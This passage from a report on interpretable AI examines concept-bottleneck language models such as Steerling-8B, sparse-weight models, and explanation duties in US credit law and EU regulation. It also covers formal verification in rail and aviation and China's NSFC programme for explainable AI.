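### How a concept bottleneck works

A concept bottleneck puts a human-readable layer inside the language model, just before the model chooses a word. Suppose the model has read "The bank refused her loan because she had missed three" and has to continue the sentence.

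1. The main network turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, h.
2. A small additional network estimates from h how strongly each named concept is present, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Consumer credit" might get 0.9 and "public transport" 0.1.
3. Each concept has its own list of numbers. The model multiplies each list by the concept's strength and adds the results together.
4. The output layer uses this sum to give every word in the vocabulary a score, and words with higher scores become more likely.

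In a strict bottleneck, only named concepts reach the output layer. Every word's score is then a sum of their contributions, but anything in the hidden state h that no concept covers is lost. For example, the output layer may receive the information that the topic is credit but not that the next word has to be plural. Gao and colleagues call this kind of loss an "alignment tax".

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, express the reason as an inequality:

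I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z)

Y is what the model must predict, Z is all the information available to the model, and C is the set of concepts computed from Z. I(Y; C) measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. Computing C from Z can lose information about Y but cannot add any.

This is consistent with Rudin. In a table of loan data, a few facts may contain nearly everything a model can reliably learn from a limited number of past loans. In text, the exact words matter, and a list of topics leaves most of them out.

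Designers can recover the lost performance by adding a residual path, which carries whatever the concepts miss. Guide Labs, the company where Madsen and colleagues work, uses this version in its language model Steerling-8B:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the named concepts' contributions. The term u is a similar sum for unnamed concepts, which the model forms during training without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains of h after subtracting both. Each word's score splits exactly into the same three parts. With invented numbers, two words might compare like this:

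| Contribution to the score | "payments" | "trains" |
|---|---|---|
| Named concept: consumer credit | 3.6 | −0.9 |
| Named concept: public transport | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Unnamed concepts | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Residual | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Total | 5.8 | 1.2 |

A lead of 4.6 makes "payments" about 100 times as likely as "trains", because the model converts scores into probabilities with an exponential function. The reader can see that consumer credit accounts for most of the lead. Without that concept's contribution, the scores would be nearly tied, at 2.2 and 2.1.

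Suppose that the residual contributed 5.0 to "payments" and everything else combined contributed only 0.8. The total, the chosen word and the score on any benchmark would be the same, but the reader would learn almost nothing.

The formula permits this because k, u and ε always add up to h. In normal use, removing the concept module after training would not change the numbers the output layer receives. The module therefore can't reduce the finished model's performance, but it also doesn't force the model to rely on concepts. That reliance has to come from training. Guide Labs, for example, trains the concepts to match labels and randomly drops some of the residual during training so that the concepts have to carry more of the information.

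### Switching the residual off

Barbiero and colleagues measured how much language models rely on the residual. They trained five small models from scratch on simple children's stories, all with the same basic GPT-2-type network, a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 623 concepts. They compared the models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. They also altered the concepts and measured how much the predictions changed.

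| Model | Perplexity | Effect of changing a concept |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque model | The baseline | None to change |
| Concepts only | More than ten times the baseline | Strong |
| Concepts plus a free residual | A small multiple of the baseline | About a third as strong |
| Concepts plus an isolated residual | Lowest of the four with concepts | About twice that of the free residual |
| Steerling's design | A small multiple of the baseline | Weakest |

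The last row is not quite comparable, because changing a concept in Steerling's design means adding numbers to earlier layers of the network.

A tenfold rise in perplexity adds 2.3 to the loss, which is enormous in a field where researchers argue over hundredths. More computation would probably not remove this gap, because 623 concepts don't contain enough information to pick the next word. The free residual makes the model fluent again by taking over much of the prediction, which reduces the concepts' influence by about two-thirds.

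Barbiero and colleagues propose an isolated residual. The concept part trains as if it were alone, and the residual then learns to correct its mistakes without changing the concept part. Anyone can therefore switch the residual off and recover a model that runs on concepts only. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design".

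The paper's results don't support so strong a conclusion. With the residual switched off, the new design's perplexity rose to about the level of the concepts-only model, so users still have to choose between fluent text and text produced entirely from readable concepts. The design does preserve the concepts' influence much better than a free residual does.

An opaque residual matters most to people who want interpretability for safety. Suppose a lender's model displays the concepts "income" and "consumer credit", while its residual responds to the applicant's neighbourhood. The displayed information is accurate, but the model may still have refused the loan because of the residual, which nobody can read. A regulator with the pneumonia case in mind might not accept such a model as interpretable.

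Users can at least see how large the residual is for each output. They could refuse to act when it is large, though each refusal would add to what they give up for interpretability. Removing the residual would not solve the whole problem, because named concepts can also contain hidden information. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" whose numbers also encode gender.

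### Steerling-8B

Madsen and colleagues described Steerling-8B in August 2026. Barbiero and colleagues call the model the largest concept-based model available. It has about 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Most language models generate one token at a time, but Steerling fills in blanks within blocks of 64 tokens, a method called diffusion.

Guide Labs' concept module has 33,732 named concepts and about 101,000 unnamed ones. Nobody had a list of concepts that large, so the company used software to extract tags from millions of documents and merge them. Another model then labelled about 11 billion passages with the resulting concepts. This automated the kind of work that had held back expert systems, but the results were mixed. When Guide Labs showed people the most typical words for each of 100 concepts, 55% of their answers said the words formed a recognisable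 concept and 17% said they were incoherent.

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling with open models of similar size on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. Much of its standing depends on one of them, a test of grade-school mathematics problems called GSM8K:

| Model | Average of all seven | GSM8K | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
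| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 13.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 17.4 | 54.6 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 48.7 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

Steerling's average is about 11% below the average of the six other models. Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability "does not come at the cost of capability", and they say the other models had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. That is true of most of them, but LLaMA2 7B, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, probably used only slightly more compute than Steerling.

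The comparison can't show that. Steerling beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek on the full average only because of GSM8K, and it falls behind both on the other six benchmarks. Its GSM8K score was 14.0 until Guide Labs added another round of training that included mathematics data, which raised it to 44.4. The gain reflects the added data, so it isn't evidence about the concept module.

After all the models were trained to follow instructions, Steerling averaged 33.6 on a different set of six benchmarks, while its peers averaged between 27.9 and 55.4. LLaDA, which also uses diffusion, scored 54.7.

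The whole shortfall cannot be attributed to interpretability. For much of the main training run, Guide Labs hid too many of the words, and the model's score on a broad knowledge test fell by about a quarter from its peak. The training text also contained little mathematics and code. To isolate the performance lost to the concept module, the company would have needed a model of the same size trained on the same data without the module. Madsen and colleagues report no such model at 8 billion parameters.

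The company ran one controlled comparison at full size, on the related question of whether teaching a model to respond to steering affects its benchmark scores. Steering means changing a concept to change what the model writes. The company repeated a short training run with and without these lessons, and the scores hardly changed. On the knowledge test, for instance, the model scored 38.4 with the lessons and 37.0 without them. Both versions contained the concept module, so the comparison doesn't measure whether the module itself lowers scores.

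They also trained small models with and without the module, and these comparisons are the best evidence for their claim. They describe the performance penalty as small and constant across scales. With the module, loss even fell faster as computation increased. The exponent α rose from 0.060 to 0.070 for ordinary language models and from 0.053 to 0.072 for diffusion models. If these exponents held at larger scales, models with the module would eventually overtake the others.

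Madsen and colleagues offer a more modest explanation. The list of concepts is the same length in every model, so the module takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and only 4% in Steerling. The smallest models do unusually badly, which makes the improvement look steeper. This does suggest that part of what models give up for interpretability shrinks as they grow.

However, the small models cover a narrow range of compute. Madsen and colleagues refer to three orders of magnitude, but the budgets they list for these runs go from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. The budgets for models with and without the module overlap only between about 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations. Steerling used 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times as many as the largest small run.

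The best-fitting curve for the small models with the module predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is a good prediction for such a large extrapolation, but by the formula for the multiplier, the 4% difference corresponds to a factor of roughly two in compute. The method is therefore too coarse to distinguish a module that requires no extra compute from one that doubles the compute needed.

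Guide Labs also tried leaving the residual out of models with about a billion parameters, so that all of the output went through the concepts. The models became so much less capable that the company kept the residual. Madsen and colleagues' evidence that a concept module reduces capability only slightly therefore applies only to modules with a residual.

### How much of Steerling people can read

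Madsen and colleagues report that the concept module, including its unnamed concepts, accounts for about 88% of Steerling's word scores, and 89% after training to follow instructions. In the invented example, the module would also account for 88% of the score for "payments", but the named concepts alone would account for only 62%. Training to follow instructions also made the named and unnamed concepts overlap more, making it harder to credit a word to one group or the other.

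Barbiero and colleagues independently tested Steerling, using only the named concepts, to see whether small input changes that shift the model's final numbers also shift its concepts. About 500 named concepts accounted for nearly all of the shift. This supports the view that the model uses its named concepts, but nobody can keep 500 concepts in mind while reading a sentence. When the researchers kept only the 16 strongest, the model's predictions got worse.

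Even a perfect concept module would explain only the model's last step. It could show that "consumer credit" raised the score of "payments", but the many layers that determined consumer credit was relevant would remain opaque. Madsen and colleagues write that they don't claim people can understand the entire model.

### Sparse weights

In 2025, Leo Gao and others at OpenAI tried to make those inner layers readable by training small language models in which nearly all the weights, or connections between units, had to be zero. In an ordinary network, each unit connects to thousands of others, so almost everything influences everything else. In the sparsest of Gao's models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

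They then took simple tasks and removed every part of the network that a task didn't need. One task was to end a piece of text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One unit detected the quotation mark, another registered whether it was single or double, and a later part of the network copied that information to the end. People could follow the whole mechanism. On average, the parts needed for a task were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss.

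The OpenAI researchers estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as similarly capable ordinary models. If the rough law for loss applied here, a sparse model that needs 100 times the computation would have a loss about 32% higher than an ordinary model given equal compute. Some of the extra computation may be avoidable, because current chips are built to multiply full tables of numbers and save little time when most entries are zero. The researchers also found it hard to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

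Sparse weights also come without labels. As Barbiero and colleagues point out, sparsity limits how a model computes but not what its parts mean, so someone still has to work out that a certain unit detects quotation marks. Models built on named concepts provide labels for those concepts, but their inner layers remain uninterpreted.

Guide Labs made the last step of Steerling partly readable and may have given up almost nothing to do so. OpenAI made small mechanisms readable throughout in its sparse models, but this took at least 100 times as much compute. A government that says it wants interpretable AI has not yet specified which of these kinds it wants to support.

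### What nobody has tested

Nobody has trained an inherently interpretable language model at the frontier, the scale of the most capable systems. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 500 times as many as Steerling. Any estimate of how much performance an interpretable model would lose at that scale is an extrapolation, and so is Madsen and colleagues' suggestion that an interpretable model of frontier quality is feasible.

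A concept module would take up less than 1% of a frontier model's parameters, and the loss of capability might be equally small, which would be less than the small models suggest. But the loss could also be larger than they suggest, because a more capable model may depend on distinctions that people have no words for, and these would have to go through the unnamed concepts or the residual. The benchmarks in these tests consist mostly of short questions. None of them measures how much capability an interpretable model gives up when it works for hours on software or research, where a rival's advantage might matter most.

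Training Steerling again without its concept module and comparing the two models would settle part of this question. The main training run took about 161,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia A100 chips. At an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour, repeating it would cost about $320,000, less than a thousandth of what MITI spent on the Fifth Generation project.

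## Markets where the law demands an explanation

American lenders have had to give refused applicants specific reasons since the 1970s, and many still score loans with tables of points that a clerk could add up by hand. The law requires lenders to give reasons but doesn't require them to use a readable model. European law is similar, and in 2026 the EU postponed its newest transparency duties before they applied. Rail and aviation regulators go further and examine how the software itself was designed.

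### What American lenders owe a refused applicant

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating, and two years later amended it to give refused applicants the right to know why. A lender who has to give a reason should find it harder to hide a prejudice, and the applicant may learn what to fix. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, now writes the detailed rules.

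Under the CFPB's regulation, a lender can't explain a refusal simply by writing that the applicant failed to reach the passing score. According to the bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender must reply within 30 days of receiving a complete application and disclose the principal reasons for any refusal. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the bureau thinks more than four are unlikely to help. They must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", even if the applicant can't see how a factor such as the age of a car relates to repaying a loan.

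But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. A letter may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

The same duty applies when a loan officer decides by judgement. The reasons must then relate to what the officer actually reviewed in the applicant's record. Nobody can inspect an officer's reasoning step by step, so lenders were giving reasons for opaque decisions long before they had neural networks.

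### One applicant on a scorecard

A scorecard awards points for each fact about an applicant and compares the total with a pass mark. Statisticians usually estimate the points by logistic regression, which treats the odds of repayment as a sum:

ln(odds) = a + b₁(x₁) + b₂(x₂) + ... + bₙ(xₙ)

Each b is a number that depends on the band a fact falls into, such as an average account age of 36 to 59 months. Statisticians then rescale these numbers and round them to whole points, often so that 20 more points double the odds.

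Suppose a lender with a pass mark of 200 scores an applicant whose accounts average 48 months. All the numbers here are invented.

| Factor | Applicant | Points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average age of accounts | 48 months | 30 | 42 | 46 |
| Accounts with a balance | 60% | 35 | 37 | 50 |
| Card debt as a share of the limit | 40% | 40 | 42 | 48 |
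| Late payments | One, three years ago | 38 | 48 | 49 |
| Recent credit inquiries | None | 45 | 34 | 37 |
| Total | | 188 | 203 | 230 |

The applicant scores 12 points below the pass mark, so the lender refuses the loan. If people at the pass mark repay with odds of 20 to 1, this applicant's odds are about 13 to 1.

To choose the reasons, the lender can use either of two methods in the CFPB's commentary, or another that gives substantially similar results. One method compares the applicant with people who barely passed. The biggest shortfalls are then the age of the accounts (12 points) and late payments (10 points). The other compares the applicant with the average of all applicants, which makes the biggest shortfalls the age of the accounts (16 points) and the share of accounts with a balance (15 points). Anyone can check how the scorecard reached 188, but if the lender gives two reasons,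 the second depends on which method it chose.

If accounts averaging 60 months earn 42 points, this applicant would pass in a year with everything else unchanged. The lender could work that out in seconds but doesn't have to tell the applicant, who normally never sees the scorecard.

### Reasons from an opaque model

Choosing reasons is easy on a scorecard because each factor adds its points regardless of the others. In a neural network, the effect of one factor can depend on the rest. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 8%, and its network puts the risk at 5% for a typical approved applicant. Young accounts alone raise it to 7%, one late payment alone raises it to 6%, and the two together raise it to 14%.

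It isn't obvious how much of the extra risk to blame on the young accounts. If they come first, they add two percentage points, from 5% to 7%. If they come after the late payment, they add eight, from 6% to 14%. Many lenders' tools use Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a factor's contribution over every possible order:

- young accounts: (2 + 8) / 2 = 5 points
- late payment: (1 + 7) / 2 = 4 points

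The two values add up to the full nine points of extra risk, and the letter lists young accounts first and the late payment second. This is accurate but omits that either factor alone would have been acceptable and that the combination caused the refusal. The lender doesn't have to mention this. The values also depend on whom the lender picks as the typical applicant, and with hundreds of factors the software has to estimate them from a sample of the orders. Other post-hoc methods may rank the factors differently, as Krishna and colleagues found.

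In a 2022 circular on such models, the CFPB took the view that a lender may not use one so complex that the lender cannot give accurate reasons for its decisions. *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, a summary by the consultancy FedFin, explains that lenders remain responsible for adverse-action notices even when another company supplies the model. In a footnote, the bureau warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate them. Read strictly, that could exclude some opaque models, but the bureau doesn't appear to have forced any lender to withdraw one on this ground.

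By 2026 the CFPB was loosening other parts of the same regulation. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026. The bureau eliminated the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for unintentionally disadvantaging a protected group, narrowed a ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted special credit programmes. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the NCLC, a consumer law centre, is strongly critical of the changes.

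None of the three changes concerns the duty to give reasons, and in August 2026 the commentary still required lenders to name the factors they had actually scored. But the effects test had given lenders a separate motive to look inside their models, because they needed to find any pattern that might make them liable, and that motive is now weaker.

### How far lenders have moved

No public register shows which kind of model each American lender uses. The best-documented case is Upstart, an online lending company whose model learns from many more facts than a traditional scorecard, including education and employment. In 2017 the CFPB promised not to act against the company over its model, in return for data about the results. Two years later the CFPB published figures from Upstart's own tests, in which the model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one would have, and the average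 interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower.

Those are large gains, though some of them probably come from the additional facts rather than a more complex model. In 2022 Upstart asked the bureau to end the arrangement because it wanted to add new variables without waiting for a review. This was pressure on the regulator's supervision rather than capability pressure. Upstart still had to tell refused applicants why it had refused them, and it could do so without giving up the model.

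The duty can also influence how an opaque model is built. In 2018 Equifax, a large American credit bureau, announced a neural network for credit scoring in which each factor can push the score in only one direction. For example, an applicant can't lose points for paying off a debt, so the letter can't give that as a reason for a low score. Nobody can follow the network's whole computation, but this constraint prevents some of the oddest results it might otherwise produce.

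British data are better, although they cover financial firms in general. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed almost 120 firms in 2024, and 75% were already using AI. Of these, 81% used some method of explanation, with Shapley values among the most common. Yet 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because another company had supplied it. Many firms seem content to adopt models they only partly understand and add explanations afterwards.

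Those explanations may not be good enough. Researchers from Stanford and the non-profit FinRegLab tested tools from seven companies on credit models. Some tools reliably found factors that mattered to a refusal and others did less well, but no tool was best at everything.

### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years it was unclear what a company had to provide.

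A mobile phone company refused a woman in Austria a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that the company refused her even though her credit score was good. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by failing to explain the logic of its assessment. She had to go back to court to have that ruling enforced, and the judges in Vienna asked the EU's highest court what the firm had to do to comply.

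According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it isn't a concise and intelligible explanation. If the firm believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to an authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interests against the customer's. A country may not exempt trade secrets altogether.

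This goes beyond the American rule, under which the lender only has to name a factor. An American lender might give the applicant assessed with the scorecard the reason "average age of accounts". A European explanation might add that an average of 60 months would have been enough.

Opaque models can meet this standard too. The lender with the neural network can rerun it without the late payment, find that the risk falls to 7%, and tell the applicant that the loan would then have gone through. That statement is exactly true of the model, and the lender can make it without knowing why the network behaves this way. A company with a readable model doesn't comply just by publishing it. A list of five rules might be clear enough for most customers, but a scorecard with forty factors probably needs an explanation. The judges were concerned with what the customer can understand, which depends only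 partly on whether an expert can read the model.

### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act (2024) sets separate duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most software that assesses people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires developers to make such a system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Developers can choose any type of model and might meet the requirement with a post-hoc tool and good instructions. Under Article 86, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, people affected by a decision based on such a system can ask the organisation that made the decision for an explanation.

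These duties were to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Armangau (2025) reported in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* that experts and members of the European Parliament regretted the retreat. Parliament nevertheless approved the AI part of the package in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. That part came into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

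| Duty | Old starting date | New starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Transparency of high-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| GDPR information about automated decisions | In force since 2018 | No change so far |

The delay also widens an exemption. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market before the new date must comply only if someone substantially modifies them later, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore release an opaque scoring system in November 2027 and stay exempt until it substantially modifies the system. Credit models need regular updating as the economy changes, so a lender may not be able to rely on this for long, depending on what regulators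 count as a substantial modification.

Legislators narrowed some of the law as well as delaying it. They removed machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk rules and tightened the definition of a "safety component". None of the eight changes Orrick lists alters the wording of the transparency duty, and two of them extend the law by adding bans on sexual deepfakes and giving the EU's AI Office stronger powers.

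According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. But Article 86 applies only to decisions based on high-risk systems, which are defined in the postponed chapter. People may therefore find it hard to use its right to an explanation before December 2027, though they have the GDPR until then.

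The Commission also wanted to change the GDPR. According to AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, the Commission proposed moving away from the general ban on purely automated decisions and reducing the information that companies owe people. The member states resisted. *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a Council of the EU note on the negotiations in April, describes a compromise that keeps the ban and its limited exceptions. The compromise also helps lenders by clarifying that they could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

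The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two sides then have to negotiate. The right that the Austrian customer used is therefore still intact but could still be weakened.

### Capability pressure or compliance trouble

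The official reasons for delaying the AI Act are mostly about compliance. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) says that member states were late in appointing authorities and that companies lacked technical standards, guidance and tools for meeting the high-risk requirements. These problems were real, and Niestadt (2026), a European Parliament research briefing also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, also describes delays with authorities and standards. A company can hardly prove that its system is "sufficiently transparent" if nobody has defined how to measure transparency.

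The Commission estimated that the changes would save €297 million to €433 million in administrative costs. It did not estimate how much accuracy European companies would lose by having to explain their systems, and it carried out no impact assessment, on the grounds that the changes were technical. It did not cite better performance by opaque models as a reason to relax the duty to explain.

But the Commission also presented the package as a way to make Europe more competitive. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna calls the final vote a "decisive step towards a more competitive European Union". Legislators also met some of industry's demands, largely agreeing to the request in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) that machinery come under its own sector's rules.

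Compliance trouble explains the delay better than capability pressure does, since the AI Act never required companies to use a method that performed worse. Fear of falling behind could still have made legislators quicker to accept the compliance argument. What the EU does once the standards exist should help show whether it did. The Commission had proposed tying the starting date to the availability of standards, but legislators chose fixed dates. If the standards are ready by December 2027 and the EU postpones the duties again, missing standards will not plausibly explain the new delay.

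### Software that regulators approve in advance

Driverless trains on line 14 of the Paris Métro have run since 1998 on software whose most critical parts come with mathematical proofs. The engineers used the B method, in which they first write down what must always be true, for instance that no section of track holds two trains. They then describe each operation, such as moving a train into the next section, and prove that it preserves this property. If they forget to require that the next section be empty, the failed proof shows them where the mistake is. They add detail in steps, prove that each step is consistent with the one before, and translate the result into ordinary code. Line 14 required almost 28,000 proofs for about 86,000 lines of code.

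European railway standards strongly recommend formal methods of this kind for the most critical software. Aviation relies more on traceability. Under the DO-178C standard, developers must trace each piece of code to a written requirement and each requirement to its tests. A neural network doesn't fit this scheme well, since nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. European aviation regulators have been working on separate guidance for machine learning since about 2020.

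These explicit methods have survived for decades because of safety, but they have also faced weak competition. The task of keeping trains apart can be specified exactly, so no statistical method does it better than a correct proof. Recognising a person on the track can't be specified that way, and neural networks do it much better than hand-written rules. Line 14 largely avoids that task by having glass doors along its platforms.

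Aviation accepted a less readable method when it performed better. Airliners have long carried a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, whose logic engineers wrote by hand. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a huge table of numbers that a computer calculated from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move. In simulations it prevented more collisions with fewer needless alarms, and American regulators have approved it. A person can look up any number in the table but cannot read the table as a set of rules. Researchers later compressed the drone version's table into small neural networks, and others proved some safety properties of those networks, so even a formal proof doesn't always require a readable model.

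Readable requirements can also be wrong. The design of Boeing's 737 MAX allowed software to push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019.

### Which conditions matter

The need for approval before sale helps explain why readable methods have survived in railways and aviation, where companies must explain a system before they can sell it. It can't explain the survival of scorecards, because American lenders don't need approval for a new scoring model. An approval requirement protects readable methods only if the regulator insists on examining a system's reasoning. The US Food and Drug Administration decides which medical devices companies may sell, but it mostly wants evidence that a device works, which the maker of an opaque model can supply. It has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, many of them neural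 networks that analyse scans.

In both credit scoring and railway signalling, interpretable methods perform nearly as well as opaque ones. On loan records, readable models come close to the best neural networks, so a lender loses little by keeping its scorecard. Card fraud is a useful comparison because it involves the same banks and customers. Banks have used neural networks to detect it since the early 1990s. Fraud patterns change quickly, each bank has millions of transactions to learn from, and a customer whose payment is declined usually has no right to written reasons. The AI Act also exempts fraud detection from its high-risk category. Because both the performance gap and the legal duty to explain differ from those in lending, the comparison can't show which matters more. A small gap is not enough by itself to keep opaque methods out, since American courts adopted COMPAS even though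 three simple rules roughly matched its performance.

This result is discouraging for a preference based on safety, which would have to survive a large gap. Upstart's figures suggest that the gap in lending may be growing as models take in more kinds of data. ACAS X suggests that even cautious regulators will give up some readability to reduce accidents, and it is hard to say they were wrong.

The last condition is that the harmed party can sue. A refused borrower in the United States can claim damages, including up to $10,000 in punitive damages, and recover legal fees. The Austrian customer had to go to court repeatedly over a €10 contract, but she obtained a ruling that binds companies across the EU. Rejected job applicants who suspect discrimination can also sue, yet American employers have widely adopted opaque software to screen applicants. Federal law generally doesn't require employers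 to tell applicants why they were rejected, so most can't tell whether they have a case.

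## China's programme for explainable AI since 2022

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), a state agency that funds basic research, started a programme in 2022 for "explainable and generalizable" AI methods. Its central aim, which NSFC has restated every year, is to combine rules with learning from data. In 2026, however, NSFC invited proposals for neural networks with at least 10 billion parameters, and none of that year's topics relied mainly on rules or logic. The programme seems to be drifting from its aim, though it is also nearing its end, and rules had only a small place in it from the start.

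### What NSFC saw as wrong with deep learning

Each year NSFC publishes a guide to the research it wants to fund. In the first, *Guide to the 2022 Annual Projects* (2022), it credited deep learning (neural networks with many layers) with important breakthroughs. It also said that people can't explain what the models do, that small deliberate changes to an input can fool them, that they need a great deal of data and computation, and that the theory behind them is weak. The programme was meant to stop deep learning from being a "black-box algorithm" by combining rules and learning in a way that would work for speech, images and video.

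Chinese officials had made this complaint before. *Proposed Guide to the First Projects of 2020* (2020), a draft guide for a separate national AI project, listed poor explainability among the inherent limits of neural networks. As a remedy, it proposed a new kind of neural network modelled more closely on the brain.

NSFC's guides have listed the same three core problems every year: working out why deep learning succeeds, building new methods by combining rules and learning, and applying AI to science. Only the second favours one kind of method. A mathematician who studies how fast neural networks learn, or a chemist who uses one to design a catalyst, fits the programme without making any model interpretable. NSFC could therefore move most of its money between these problems without rewriting its aims.

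### Third-generation AI

The idea of combining rules and learning owes much to Zhang Bo, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing. *Toward the Third Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Zhu and Su, 2020) divides the field's history into generations by what each one used. The first built explicit reasoning systems from knowledge, algorithms and computing power. The second, deep learning, replaced knowledge with data. A third would combine knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power.

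In 2022 and 2023, NSFC's guides called for fusing "data-driven" machine learning with "knowledge-driven" symbolic computing, which is almost exactly Zhang's formula. NSFC had also funded the 2020 paper. The guides don't credit Zhang, so the influence is likely but not documented.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of the Alps. An image recogniser labelled it correctly with 94.39% confidence. After the researchers added noise too faint for a person to notice, the recogniser labelled the picture a dog with 99.99% confidence. They argue that such a network learns recurring fragments of images rather than meaningful parts. One unit that helped to recognise birds responded to a small patch of the head, but responded just as strongly to similar patches in pictures of people, horses and beer bottles.

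Their main proposal, the dual-space model, would handle a picture of a dog roughly like this:

1. A neural network turns the picture into a list of numbers. This is the continuous space, which corresponds to perception.
2. Using knowledge about what dogs look like, the system converts these numbers into symbols for parts, such as a head, legs and a tail. Zhang and colleagues call this step "raising".
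3. A reasoning program works with the symbols. It concludes that the picture shows a dog because the parts are there, and it can combine this with other knowledge about dogs.

The program would then report a dog in the Alps only if faint noise changed the numbers enough to produce a false head, false legs and a false tail. A person could also check which parts the program thought it had found. But a neural network would still convert the numbers into symbols, so a person could follow the reasoning only down to the symbols, much as the loan rules were readable only down to the external risk estimate. Someone would also have to supply the knowledge. Zhang and colleagues hoped to reduce this work by extracting knowledge from text automatically, as IBM's quiz program Watson had done.

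They also describe a single-space model, which keeps all the processing inside a neural network. Words become lists of numbers too, so the network can calculate with text and images together. To make it more readable, the researchers change what it is trained to minimise:

L = −log p(y | x, h) + λ × L_I(φ(x), s)

The first term is the ordinary loss for the correct answer y, given the input x and the network's hidden features h. In the second term, φ(x) is the network's features and s is the topics that a program has extracted from human descriptions of the same images or videos. L_I grows as the features differ more from those topics. If λ is zero, this is ordinary deep learning. A larger λ brings the features closer to topics that people recognise, but may reduce accuracy. Guide Labs later took a similar approach when it trained Steerling's concepts to match labels.

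Zhang and colleagues recommended pursuing both the dual-space and single-space models. The dual-space model imitates the brain, which scientists understand poorly. The single-space model relies on deep learning, and nobody knew to what extent better algorithms could fix its flaws. The team proposed joining the two in a triple-space model, in which lists of numbers with some meaning sit between the raw features and the symbols. Because the proposal included deep learning, a neural network in NSFC's programme isn't by itself a departure from third-generation AI. The proposal was far from proven. A system the team built along single-space lines did only slightly better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about textbook diagrams.

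### Five annual guides

NSFC's planned spending can be calculated from the number and size of the awards in each guide. In *Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects* (2023), for example, NSFC planned 25 to 30 exploratory projects at about 0.8 million yuan each and six to eight key projects at about 3 million each, for a total of 38 to 48 million yuan. These planned amounts cover direct costs over three or four years, and the actual awards may differ.

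| Year | Planned new awards, million yuan | Topic that mainly combines rules or logic with learning | Topics that mention explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 34–44 | Data-driven and knowledge-driven AI (exploratory) | 3 of 12 |
| 2023 | 38–48 | Data-driven and knowledge-driven AI (exploratory) | 5 of 18 |
| 2024 | Up to about 38 | Logical reasoning, knowledge and rules (key) | 4 of 19 |
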